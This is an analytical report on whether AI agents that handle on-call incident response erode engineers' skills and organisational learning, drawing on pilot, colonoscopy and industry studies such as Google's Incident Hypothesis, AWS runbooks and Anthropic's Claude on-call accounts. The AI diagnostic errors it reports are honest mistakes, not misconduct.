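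This advice makes sense for clearing a queue, but a company that follows it also stops checking the cases that would reveal what its agent misses. On-call agents also dismiss alerts as harmless, and some of those will be near misses. If engineers trust an agent's judgment that an alert is harmless as readily as Bono's analysts did, asking them to skim the dismissed alerts will recover few of the near misses.

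### Which skills airline pilots kept

Airline pilots offer some evidence of what happens to a skill after years of disuse, because cockpit computers took over much of their work decades ago. An experiment of an hour or two cannot show such long-term effects. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots into a NASA simulator for about five hours and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

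The pilots could still handle the aircraft, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer turned off. With both off, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses as they neared the airport. Their speeds drifted more often, which Casner and colleagues regard as rustiness.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to think ahead or work out what was wrong. None of the 16 practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed that part of the test without a mistake. The researchers also broke three instruments and disabled the warnings that normally identify the fault.

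| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who failed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Recognize the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Diagnose a faulty altimeter | 3 |
| Diagnose a faulty heading indicator | 7 |
| Diagnose false airspeed readings | 1 |

Each time, nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to compare the suspect instrument with the others in the cockpit and act before it misled them. All but one eventually diagnosed the false airspeed readings, but by then 15 had let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

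Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots may keep their skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they don't. Less capable pilots may also pay less attention, and a test on 16 people can't separate the two explanations.

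A single day of testing also cannot prove that the pilots lost any skill. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the same pilots once navigated, and no comparison group who had flown without automation. They relied instead on the pilots' reports of thorough early training. An older experiment partly fills this gap because it tested the same pilots before and after a break. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

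If on-call skills divide in the same way, an engineer who has relied on an agent for years will still know how to undo a deployment or restart a server. But she will be slower to keep track of what the team has ruled out, or to realize that a monitoring chart is wrong and the service is fine, which are the skills needed in hard incidents. The loss may be even worse for on-call engineers than for pilots, because a pilot in the cockpit can choose to follow along while the computer navigates, but an engineer can't follow an agent's work while asleep.

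The pilots' results also give companies little reason to expect that drills can replace lost practice. Pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three failures than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that this practice covers only a few familiar faults.

### From single people to whole companies

All of these researchers tested people one at a time, and no participant worked with an AI for more than a few hours. A company learns through many people over several years, so the results could overstate or understate how much AI affects what a company learns.

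These experiments may exaggerate the loss of learning. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to hurry, and Balepur and colleagues did not tell students that questions about their code would follow. Neither group would need the knowledge after the experiment. An engineer who will be on call for the same service next month has a reason to find out what the agent did, and can do so the next morning, when no customers are waiting. The experiments are better evidence of what people absorb during an outage than of what they could learn from a good postmortem.

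These experiments may also miss losses that build up over time. A programmer who misses one concept in one library can learn it later, but a new engineer who starts every investigation from an agent's conclusion may never develop the habit of forming her own, an effect that can't be observed in an afternoon.

Colleagues normally catch one another's mistakes, but this protection weakens if they all read the same AI verdict. In Bono's trial, analysts without AI missed 17% of the malicious emails that the agent would have cleared. If two such analysts checked each email independently, both would miss about 3% of them. The same calculation gives 21% for analysts who saw the agent's verdict, and the true figure would probably be higher, because two people who have read the same wrong verdict are no longer independent. A company that assigns two people to check its agent may therefore get little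 more protection than one would provide. None of the experiments tested this with teams, and none measured whether teammates' mental models drift apart.

Individual losses do not necessarily become losses for the organization, because a company can also store lessons in software. Comparing engineers who have agents with engineers who don't would require a company to accept slower repairs in half of its services for a year. A less disruptive design compares people's unaided work before and after AI is introduced, as researchers have done with doctors who perform colonoscopies.

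## Measurements from operations teams that use agents

No operations team appears to have published a test of what its engineers can do unaided before and after adopting agents. Teams that use agents have mostly published how quickly they restore service, and one team at AWS measured changes in its runbook. The closest field evidence on human ability comes from the colonoscopy clinics, where doctors kept doing part of their work without AI.

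### How much faster teams restore service

Google has the strongest evidence on speed because it ran an A/B test, comparing incidents with and without a tool called Incident Hypothesis. The tool gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and a way to check it, but takes no action itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cut the average time to mitigate by 10%, but they give neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error.

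They also report a much larger cut, about 44%, from investigation dashboards that gather the relevant charts, similar past incidents and runbook pages for each outage. This figure covers only "supported incidents", and they don't explain how they calculated it. Google's product teams have written more than a hundred automated checks for the dashboards, probably for failures they already understood. If Google compared supported incidents with all the others, part of the 44% could be because the supported ones were easier.

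*Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in a large computing infrastructure. Among several thousand incidents, the median time from detection to mitigation was about a third as long when engineers had called on the agent. In a second comparison, based on the dates when experts gave the agent instructions for their own systems, the reduction was about 52% (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). The interval accounts only for chance, and the paper acknowledges that the incidents, the staffing and the quality of monitoring may also have differed. Engineers may, for instance, call on an agent mainly for problems they expect it to solve.

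The largest reported effects come from agents that act without approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that an agent for network operations resolved well-understood incidents about a hundred times faster than people did, and that far fewer incidents needed an engineer. The paper counts preserved knowledge as another benefit, because playbooks now contain procedures that only senior engineers used to know. This improves the records, but engineers who handle fewer incidents get less practice as well as more sleep, and the drop in incidents doesn't show how much either matters.

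All these percentages measure either people and software working together or software working alone. They don't measure whether engineers checked the software's output or acted on it without reading it.

### How human responses train and grade Google's agent

Google reconstructs how people handled past incidents and calls these reconstructions "human trajectories". Its agent uses them as examples to learn from, and Google also grades the agent against them.

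Google sorts its grading data into Bronze, Silver and Gold labels by quality. Software produces the Bronze labels using rules of thumb. Software also produces the Silver labels, but Google checks them statistically against the Gold labels, which human experts have verified. Every night, Google tests the agent on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning against Gold examples, and a stricter program checks the repair. The agent gets no credit for proposing to roll back a release unless it names the exact program and version. The agent gains more autonomy only after sustained success against the Gold data.

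Poor labels can make an agent look less accurate or more accurate than it is. If the agent chose the right repair in 95% of incidents but one Bronze label in ten was wrong, it would seem to be right only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90). But if the labelling software tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, the agent's measured accuracy will be too high. Google therefore has experts review a varied sample of incidents.

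On-call engineers supply Gold labels too. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests what the repair was, and she accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This takes little effort and happens while she still remembers the incident. However, a tired engineer may accept a plausible but wrong suggestion, much as Bono's analysts accepted wrong all-clears.

If people respond to fewer incidents, this supply will shrink, and old labels can't fully replace new ones because the nightly test uses recent incidents. With 400 Gold examples, Google could measure a 95% success rate to within about two percentage points. With 40, the margin would be about seven points, too wide to reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. The remaining human responses would also come mostly from incidents the agent had given up on, so Google would learn little from them about how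 well it handles routine ones.

Google could ask experts to review incidents that the agent handled, and the agent's complete log would be easier to follow than scattered chat messages. But they would be judging the agent's account with no independent human investigation to compare it with. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report whether the supply of Gold labels is growing or shrinking, so the shortage is a prediction based on the design.

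The same system also learns from failures without waiting for a person. In one example, the agent misdiagnosed an incident and failed to repair it. The grading model then wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. If Google carries out such plans, the agent will get better at handling similar incidents, even if no engineer does.

### A growing runbook at AWS

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, measured what happened to a team's records over 17 weeks and 232 tickets. The team was eight on-call engineers at AWS who ran an online data reporting service. A ticket is the record that an alarm or a customer opens when something needs attention. In the first phase, an agent consulted the runbook and posted an assessment on each new ticket. In the second phase, another agent also read each resolved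 ticket, compared the engineers' actions with the runbook, and proposed edits to the runbook for them to review.

The table uses D'Antonio and Xie's weekly figures. The averages and ratios are calculated from them.

| | First phase (8 weeks) | Second phase (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Files in the runbook | 57 to 73 | 75 to 80 |
| Words | 61,392 to 75,662 | 75,892 to 81,858 |
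| Headings per 1,000 words | 10.9 to 11.2 | 11.3 to 11.3 |
| Specificity score | 0.579 to 0.576 | 0.576 to 0.569 |
| Runbook updates submitted | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |

The runbook grew by 23% in the first phase, before any agent proposed edits, and by only 8% in the second. The proposals therefore can't explain most of the growth. The first agent's assessments may have shown engineers what was missing, or the engineers may have written more because they were being studied. The proposals may still have helped in the second phase, despite the slower growth. Tickets doubled in that phase, and D'Antonio and Xie noticed that the team made fewer updates per ticket in its busiest weeks. The engineers may also have already filled the most obvious gaps.

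D'Antonio and Xie chose their measures after asking the engineers what was wrong with the runbook. The engineers complained that it contained too little, that they couldn't find things in it, and that it was vague. Word count measured the first problem and headings the second. For vagueness, D'Antonio and Xie used a standard formula from text search, which scores each word on a page as

(f / f_max) × (1 + log(1 + (N + 1)/(n + 1)))

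where f is how often the word appears on the page, f_max is how often the page's most frequent word appears, N is the number of pages, and n is the number of pages containing the word. A page's specificity is the average score of its different words. A word scores highly if one page uses it a lot and few other pages use it at all.

The score is a poor test of whether instructions are precise. In one week, the word "data" scored about 50 across the runbook, while the name of a database column scored 0.008 because it appeared only once, on a page that used other words far more often. An engineer with a broken report would probably find the column name more useful. D'Antonio and Xie are reluctant to draw conclusions from the score, and its slight fall is weak evidence that the runbook became vaguer. The number of headings is also only a rough measure of whether people can find what they need.

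D'Antonio and Xie did not follow a similar team without an agent for comparison, and they give no figures for this team from before it started using one. The runbook might have grown anyway as the engineers added features to the service.

Resolution times varied too much to show an effect. In the first phase, the weekly average for alarm tickets ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days. D'Antonio and Xie see a downward trend after the third week, but the third week was the worst, so some improvement was likely regardless of the agent. The average for the whole second phase was slightly higher than for the first. A single incident can open several tickets, and a ticket may stay open for reasons unrelated to how hard the incident was to diagnose. D'Antonio and Xie would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system did not record it.

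In two incidents, the quality of the records depended on someone who knew the system. In one, a faulty internal library caused a failure that the runbook didn't cover, and the agent offered a loosely related page. The on-call engineer found the cause by intuition and wrote a new page. In the other, the agent proposed an edit that told people to check a log file that did not exist for the service, and a reviewer rejected the edit.

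D'Antonio and Xie also write that new team members learned procedures faster and that different engineers began to resolve incidents in similar ways, but they measured neither change. They regard the similarity as a gain in consistency, though it could also mean that the team tries fewer approaches and is less likely to discover a better one.

### What an agent gains from its own memory

D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own feedback, because it may convince itself of a wrong solution. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that does learn from its own experience. After each repair, the agent writes a playbook for confirming and fixing that fault, with placeholders instead of service names. It also writes a detector, a small program that watches for the fault and points to the playbook.

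Li and colleagues tested the agent on simulated faults adapted from SREGym, so their results only indicate what stored experience might do for a company. They let the agent build its memory on 50 incidents, then stopped it from adding more. Next they gave it 30 incidents with familiar faults in new places and 30 with unfamiliar faults, and compared it with an agent that had no memory.

| | Without memory | With memory |
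|---|---|---|
| Median time, familiar faults | 584 seconds | 282 seconds |
| Diagnosed and repaired, familiar faults | 63.3% | 60% |
| Diagnosed and repaired, unfamiliar faults | 56.7% | 56.7% |

Memory halved the agent's time on familiar faults but did not help it solve more of them, since the success rates of 63.3% and 60% differ by only one incident. With unfamiliar faults, the detectors pointed to irrelevant playbooks in nine of the 30 incidents. The agent rejected these playbooks and was no less accurate, though it processed about 18% more text in the median incident.

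How the agent stored its experience made a big difference. In a longer test of 200 incidents, Li and colleagues also tried two agents that kept full histories of past incidents instead of playbooks.

| What the agent could consult | Incidents diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier incidents | 62.7% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 65.4% |
| Past incidents chosen by similarity of text | 59.4% |
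| Summaries of all past incidents, which it searched itself | 31.8% |

The first two results differ by only about five incidents, which could be chance, but the fall to 31.8% is too large to be chance. Agents that searched the histories tended to fix on the first one that looked relevant and keep pursuing its explanation when later evidence pointed elsewhere. Hochstein worries that people and agents who work alone fixate in the same way. Simply giving agents every old postmortem could therefore make them worse at diagnosis. Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout, and the stronger models of late 2026 may be less easily misled.

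The agent never deletes a playbook for lack of use. Li and colleagues reason that a playbook needed once a year may hold the knowledge that the agent could not work out again. Levitt and March thought that organizations lose this kind of knowledge most easily, and software can keep it with almost no effort. But the test rewarded the agent for repairing a fault each time it returned. It did not measure whether experience helped anyone prevent the fault, or whether reading the playbooks would help an engineer understand the system better.

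### Doctors who worked with and without AI

On-call work has no measure of individual skill comparable to the adenoma detection rate, which clinics use to partly judge doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer.

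In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, when the doctors were getting used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

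The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

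Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking, a gap that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. Zhou also expects that differences between the patients remained after the adjustment. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

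The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection, so the drop suggests that the patients or the pace of work had changed, although it is small enough to be due to chance.

Later studies have not confirmed the loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at one centre in Japan and found no decline in unaided detection after the centre began using AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

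The main follow-up from 2026 was *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of five millimetres or more.

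| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors found significantly more with AI, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Adjusting for differences between patients almost eliminated the less experienced doctors' apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3%.

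This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning their job over about two years, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear once the AI is gone, in which case both studies could be right.

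A far larger American study measured only how well doctors perform with AI. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, it covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for military veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI and fell slightly at 97 that did not. The lead author, Jason Dominitz, still considers deskilling an open question. The hospital network has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which will leave it without a comparison group.

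Colonoscopies are only partly comparable to outages. The doctors still examined every patient themselves, so AI could make them less alert but did not take away their practice. An engineer who sleeps while an agent repairs the service loses the practice too, so even firm proof that doctors keep their skills would not show that engineers do. Diagnosing a complex outage can also take hours of reasoning, whereas spotting a growth on a screen takes a moment.

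### Repeats, unaided diagnosis and knowledge of the system

None of these teams reports whether incidents it had already reviewed recurred less often after it adopted an agent. D'Antonio and Xie's team could have checked whether faults with a new runbook page came back and, if so, whether engineers resolved them faster. Without that data, nobody can tell whether the extra 20,000 words made the service more reliable.

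The teams have not published tests of unaided diagnosis either. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of a hospital workplace, describes a very small attempt at one in radiation treatment. At a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, the specialists who plan radiation doses, to make a plan from scratch without AI. The researchers took the result as a sign of deskilling. An informal exercise with so few people can't show how much skill the dosimetrists had lost, but it shows that a first test can take little effort.

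Companies that use agents for only some incidents already have part of the data. *Diviner* compares assisted incidents with unassisted ones, and its operators could also check whether engineers who often use the agent have become slower without it. They would have to account for the fact that the incidents engineers choose to handle alone may differ from the rest. This would be less of a problem for Google if its A/B test withheld hypotheses at random.

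Such an analysis would also show whether the reported gains in speed are real. Budzyń and colleagues point out that AI could look better in a trial partly because doctors have become worse without it. Suppose Google's engineers took 50 minutes per incident before they had the tool, and now take 48 minutes with it but 53 when Google withholds it, because they have come to rely on it. An A/B test would show a saving of about 9%, although the engineers are only 4% faster than before. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say whether the same engineers worked both with and without hypotheses, so nobody outside Google can tell whether such reliance affected the 10%.

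Engineers' knowledge of the system has received even less attention. None of the teams reports testing whether its engineers still share an accurate understanding of how their services depend on one another. An AWS team of eight could have run such a test in an afternoon at the start of the 17 weeks and again at the end.

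## Reports from teams that put agents on call

Without tests of unaided skill, outsiders have to rely mostly on self-reports from engineers who work with agents. Two of the more detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One engineer there worries about what he and his colleagues will stop learning, while another describes a similar arrangement and hardly mentions a drawback.

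### Fraud found, a lost cache missed

In his March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes working on the team that keeps Claude available to customers. He says Claude can't fix itself, and points out that his team is still hiring. But he now turns to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards, because it can run many queries at once and doesn't get bored of reading logs.

On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models was returning server errors. Claude traced them to the code that processes images, then read some of the failing requests and found exactly 22 images in each. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000. Most accounts in the batch had never sent a request, and Claude concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug for another team and not called in the people who deal with account abuse.

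Anthropic therefore learned something that a tired engineer would probably have missed, which supports Tane's argument that agents can examine more than people have time to. The investigation also depended on what Palcuie already knew, because he had written Claude a guide to how a request travels through Anthropic's servers.

Claude did much worse with a different kind of outage. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and its servers keep intermediate results in a cache to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each piece. If they lose the cache, they suddenly have to reprocess a lot of text. On Palcuie's charts, requests roughly double at the moment the errors appear. Each time, Claude blamed higher demand and said Anthropic needed more servers. The invented shop's engineer made much the same mistake when she added database capacity.

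Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. He could add a note about lost caches to its instructions, but he expects it to keep confusing correlation with causation in situations the note doesn't cover. He recognizes this kind of outage because he has been through it so often. He thinks a new colleague would accept Claude's capacity explanation immediately. That colleague could learn a false lesson and have no earlier outages to compare it with. Palcuie was describing the models of early 2026, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

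### What senior and junior engineers stop getting

Palcuie learned Anthropic's serving system by being on call for it alone for three months, which he found a fast, effective and very stressful way to learn. More recently, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had not yet trained for on-call work used Claude to examine the logs of a crash. Claude found the failing line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. Palcuie doesn't claim to know whether his colleague came to understand the system as well as he did after his three months alone with it.

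He calls this the learning problem and says he has not resolved it. It is unclear what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and suggests undoing a release, and she approves it and it works.

He worries that senior engineers would have less motivation to remove the causes of incidents. A company could share on-call duty among a hundred engineers who each did it once a year, but companies give it to a small team because people who keep getting woken up make fixing the cause their priority. If an agent answers the alerts, nobody feels that pressure. He also worries that junior engineers would lose practice, the problem Bainbridge described, because they would no longer handle the easy incidents. They might then misjudge how to respond to a serious incident that the model can't fix.

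The argument about motivation conflicts with Palcuie's hope, expressed in the same talk, that agents will take over routine repairs so that engineers can build systems in which whole classes of incident cannot happen. Early in his career, a senior colleague told him that nobody gets promoted for fixing incidents, and he now agrees. An engineer who sleeps through the night has more time for prevention but less personal reason to do it. Discomfort rarely led Tucker and Edmondson's nurses to pursue causes. It may do so more often for on-call engineers, who can often change the software that woke them, whereas a nurse can't redesign the hospital's linen supply. A team could check whether prevention increases or decreases by counting its second-order fixes before and after it adopts an agent, but Palcuie gives no such count.

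Postmortems used to be part of the training as well. Palcuie would ask a junior engineer who had played a small part in an incident to write it up, so she would learn how the pieces of the system fit together. Now he gives Claude the chat thread, the meeting transcript and a template. Claude writes a readable and convincing draft, but it tends to jump to a single root cause when several things contributed. It also doesn't know the system's history, such as why a team never tested its backup database. When drafts like these spread through a company without a person checking them, Palcuie says, "there's a loss of truth that happens, and I've seen it".

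That last remark deserves more weight than Palcuie's other worries because he reports having seen this harm, while he only fears the others. It also matches Hochstein's prediction. But Palcuie gives no example, so it's hard to judge how serious the loss was.

Palcuie's team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and the postmortem is not official until people have dealt with every one. This catches only the gaps that Claude flags, and in the cache outages it stated the wrong cause as fact. A junior engineer could learn some of what writing the whole document used to teach by working through the to-dos, but Palcuie doesn't say who does that work.

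### When the agent keeps the journal

In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, published by September 2026, Sachin Malhotra gives a much happier account. His team runs continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of every code change. At ten one night, a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. This would once have meant an hour's work for him, but he asked Claude instead. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning, and that it was safe to switch the feature off. His colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were back.

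Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In the fastest cases it names the cause within four minutes. Malhotra doesn't report how often the first analysis is right, but he says it is sometimes wrong and that human intuition still matters. The article promotes the product it describes.

The two accounts probably differ for reasons besides marketing. A failure in continuous integration mostly delays Anthropic's own engineers, and Malhotra's team can often reverse it by switching off a feature. Palcuie deals with outages that customers notice within minutes, some of which have misleading symptoms. Malhotra's team also has far more changes to handle, because Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Malhotra thinks only agents can keep up. If he is right, a team without agents would investigate fewer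 failures, and it would miss lessons too.

Malhotra's setup includes a file called lessons.md. After each incident, Claude adds what happened, the cause, the fix and anything worth remembering. It reads the file at the start of every new investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into a longer guide. The guide for one class of bug runs to 617 lines and contains every step he takes in a typical investigation. He made it by working through an incident with Claude step by step, then having Claude write up what they had done.

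Anthropic as an organization has learned something here, but it is less clear that anyone else on Malhotra's team has. Software developer Martin Fowler distinguished between the two in *Fragments* after a retreat for senior engineers in June 2026: "Agents don't learn, the best they can do is update the context" (Fowler, 2026). He wants agents to document every repair carefully and the lessons to reach the developers who wrote the code.

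Malhotra's favourite entry in the file shows how a person can learn from it. He had once assumed a cause based on a configuration file without checking the measurements, and Claude recorded the rule "query the data first, then theorize". Malhotra read the rule and evidently remembered it. Claude will follow it whoever is on call, so a colleague who never opens the file will still get better investigations, but won't learn how to do them.

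The 617-line guide is good because Malhotra already knew how to diagnose that class of bug. Someone will have to work out the steps for a new class of bug, and if Claude does this alone, any mistakes in its reasoning will go into the new guide. For a similar reason, D'Antonio and Xie advised against letting an agent read its own feedback, but Malhotra's team allows it. If Claude had recorded "not enough capacity" in its feedback after each lost cache, every later investigation would have started with that wrong idea until a person corrected the entry.

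The lessons.md file may also record near misses. Claude reads every alert and decides whether to wake someone. In an example Malhotra gives, it pages the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a known deployment, and otherwise writes a note in the file. That is better than ignoring minor alerts because there are too many, but Claude is more likely to see the note than anyone on the team. The team does get daily and weekly summaries, and engineers investigate in a shared channel where any of them can redirect Claude. This should preserve more shared understanding than private conversations with an agent would.

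### A diagnosis and a one-sentence reply

The team that runs the servers for Amazon's coding tool Kiro gives its engineers an even smaller part in the investigation. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with each claim linked to the query behind it. According to Kiro, the on-call engineer then read it, made a decision and typed one sentence. The agent had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem, so the engineer still had a judgment to make. But the agent had already ruled out the other explanations, and following such dead ends taught the invented shop's engineer that extra capacity wouldn't help.

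A week earlier, the same agent had avoided the mistake that Claude kept making for Palcuie. An alarm looked like a capacity shortage across an entire model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% came from two groups of servers. This led to a hidden bug in another system that Kiro depends on. The team says its engineers could have done the same analysis, but not in the middle of an incident on a weekend night. One success and one recurring failure, at different companies, can't show how often agents confuse capacity shortages with other problems.

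Kiro's agent has 107 playbooks and loads only the one that matches the problem. After an unfamiliar incident, it drafts a new playbook or a change to an old one, and engineers review the draft. The team also stores its hundreds of corrections and supplies them to every later session. At least once, the software that captures lessons wrongly accepted whatever text was pending.

| Team | What the agent writes | What people do with it |
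|---|---|---|
| Palcuie's, at Anthropic | Draft postmortems and shift handovers | Resolve every to-do before a postmortem becomes official |
| Malhotra's, at Anthropic | A file of lessons, which it updates automatically, and reports for the team | Move recurring patterns into longer guides |
| Kiro's, at Amazon | Playbooks and summaries of closed tickets | Review new playbooks and prune the library, with help from a nightly program |

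At least one engineer has a reason to think about each new lesson when reviewing it, so Kiro's arrangement probably teaches people more than a file that updates itself. But checking a playbook is more like reading a postmortem than diagnosing a failure. The Kiro team began with years of runbooks and incident notes that people had written. Its reviewers also learned the work before they had an agent, and the team doesn't explain how the next reviewers will develop the same judgment.

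### Agents that watch training runs

AI labs also have on-call work that few other companies share. Training a large model takes weeks or months of computation, and somebody has to watch for faults that would waste it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how well agents do this and other research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human help at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users.

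At 79%, agents fall short about one time in five, and a person has to notice when they do. That is hard when an agent misses a problem, because the researcher sees only a reassuring report. Bono's analysts were bad at catching such errors.

OpenAI's agents have improved on longer work too. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If so, some of the rise reflects what researchers learned about their agents, which is a kind of organizational learning, though it may not apply to the next model.

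Researchers also have little time to follow what any one agent does. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each researcher uses an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent the whole workday reading what the agents had done would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Agents probably spend some of the 46 hours waiting for programs to finish, so there may be less work to review than this figure suggests.

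Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking both how much research AI performs and how well people oversee it. By Anthropic's figures, as reported by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude responds to an incident by diagnosing a broken pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. This is L2 on Google's scale.

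Outsiders can check little of this. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A lab that found its researchers were losing the ability to diagnose failing training runs might have the same commercial reason to keep quiet.

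### Fears about apprenticeship

Many experienced engineers share Palcuie's concern about junior engineers. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) summarizes the June retreat that Fowler attended, where senior technologists held 40 informal sessions. In at least six, people independently raised the fear that juniors would never struggle with real production incidents and so would not develop judgment.

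Participants at an earlier retreat, in February, reached a different view. Willison (2026) quotes their findings that junior engineers were better with AI tools than senior ones, and that the "real concern" was mid-level engineers. Many of them had joined the industry during a ten-year hiring boom and might never have learned the fundamentals. Both views could be correct, since a junior engineer can be quick with an agent and still struggle without one. The February findings also suggest that some engineers had gaps before agents arrived, so if a company discovers weak diagnostic skills in 2027, agents may not be the cause.

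One of Budichenko's slides for a 2026 conference of reliability engineers lists juniors who never learned manual skills and seniors whose skills had degraded, but it doesn't show how common either is. The agreement among all these people is weaker evidence than it appears, because they attend the same events and read the same arguments, and nobody at the retreats tested a junior engineer.

### How well people judge what AI does for them

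Surveys of technical workers have mostly asked about productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates, because people use AI to do extra things that are quick but don't matter much, such as building an elaborate dashboard.

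METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It also criticizes Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, including one of 132 people in 2025. METR guesses that respondents imagine doing all their current tasks by hand, although without AI they would have skipped many.

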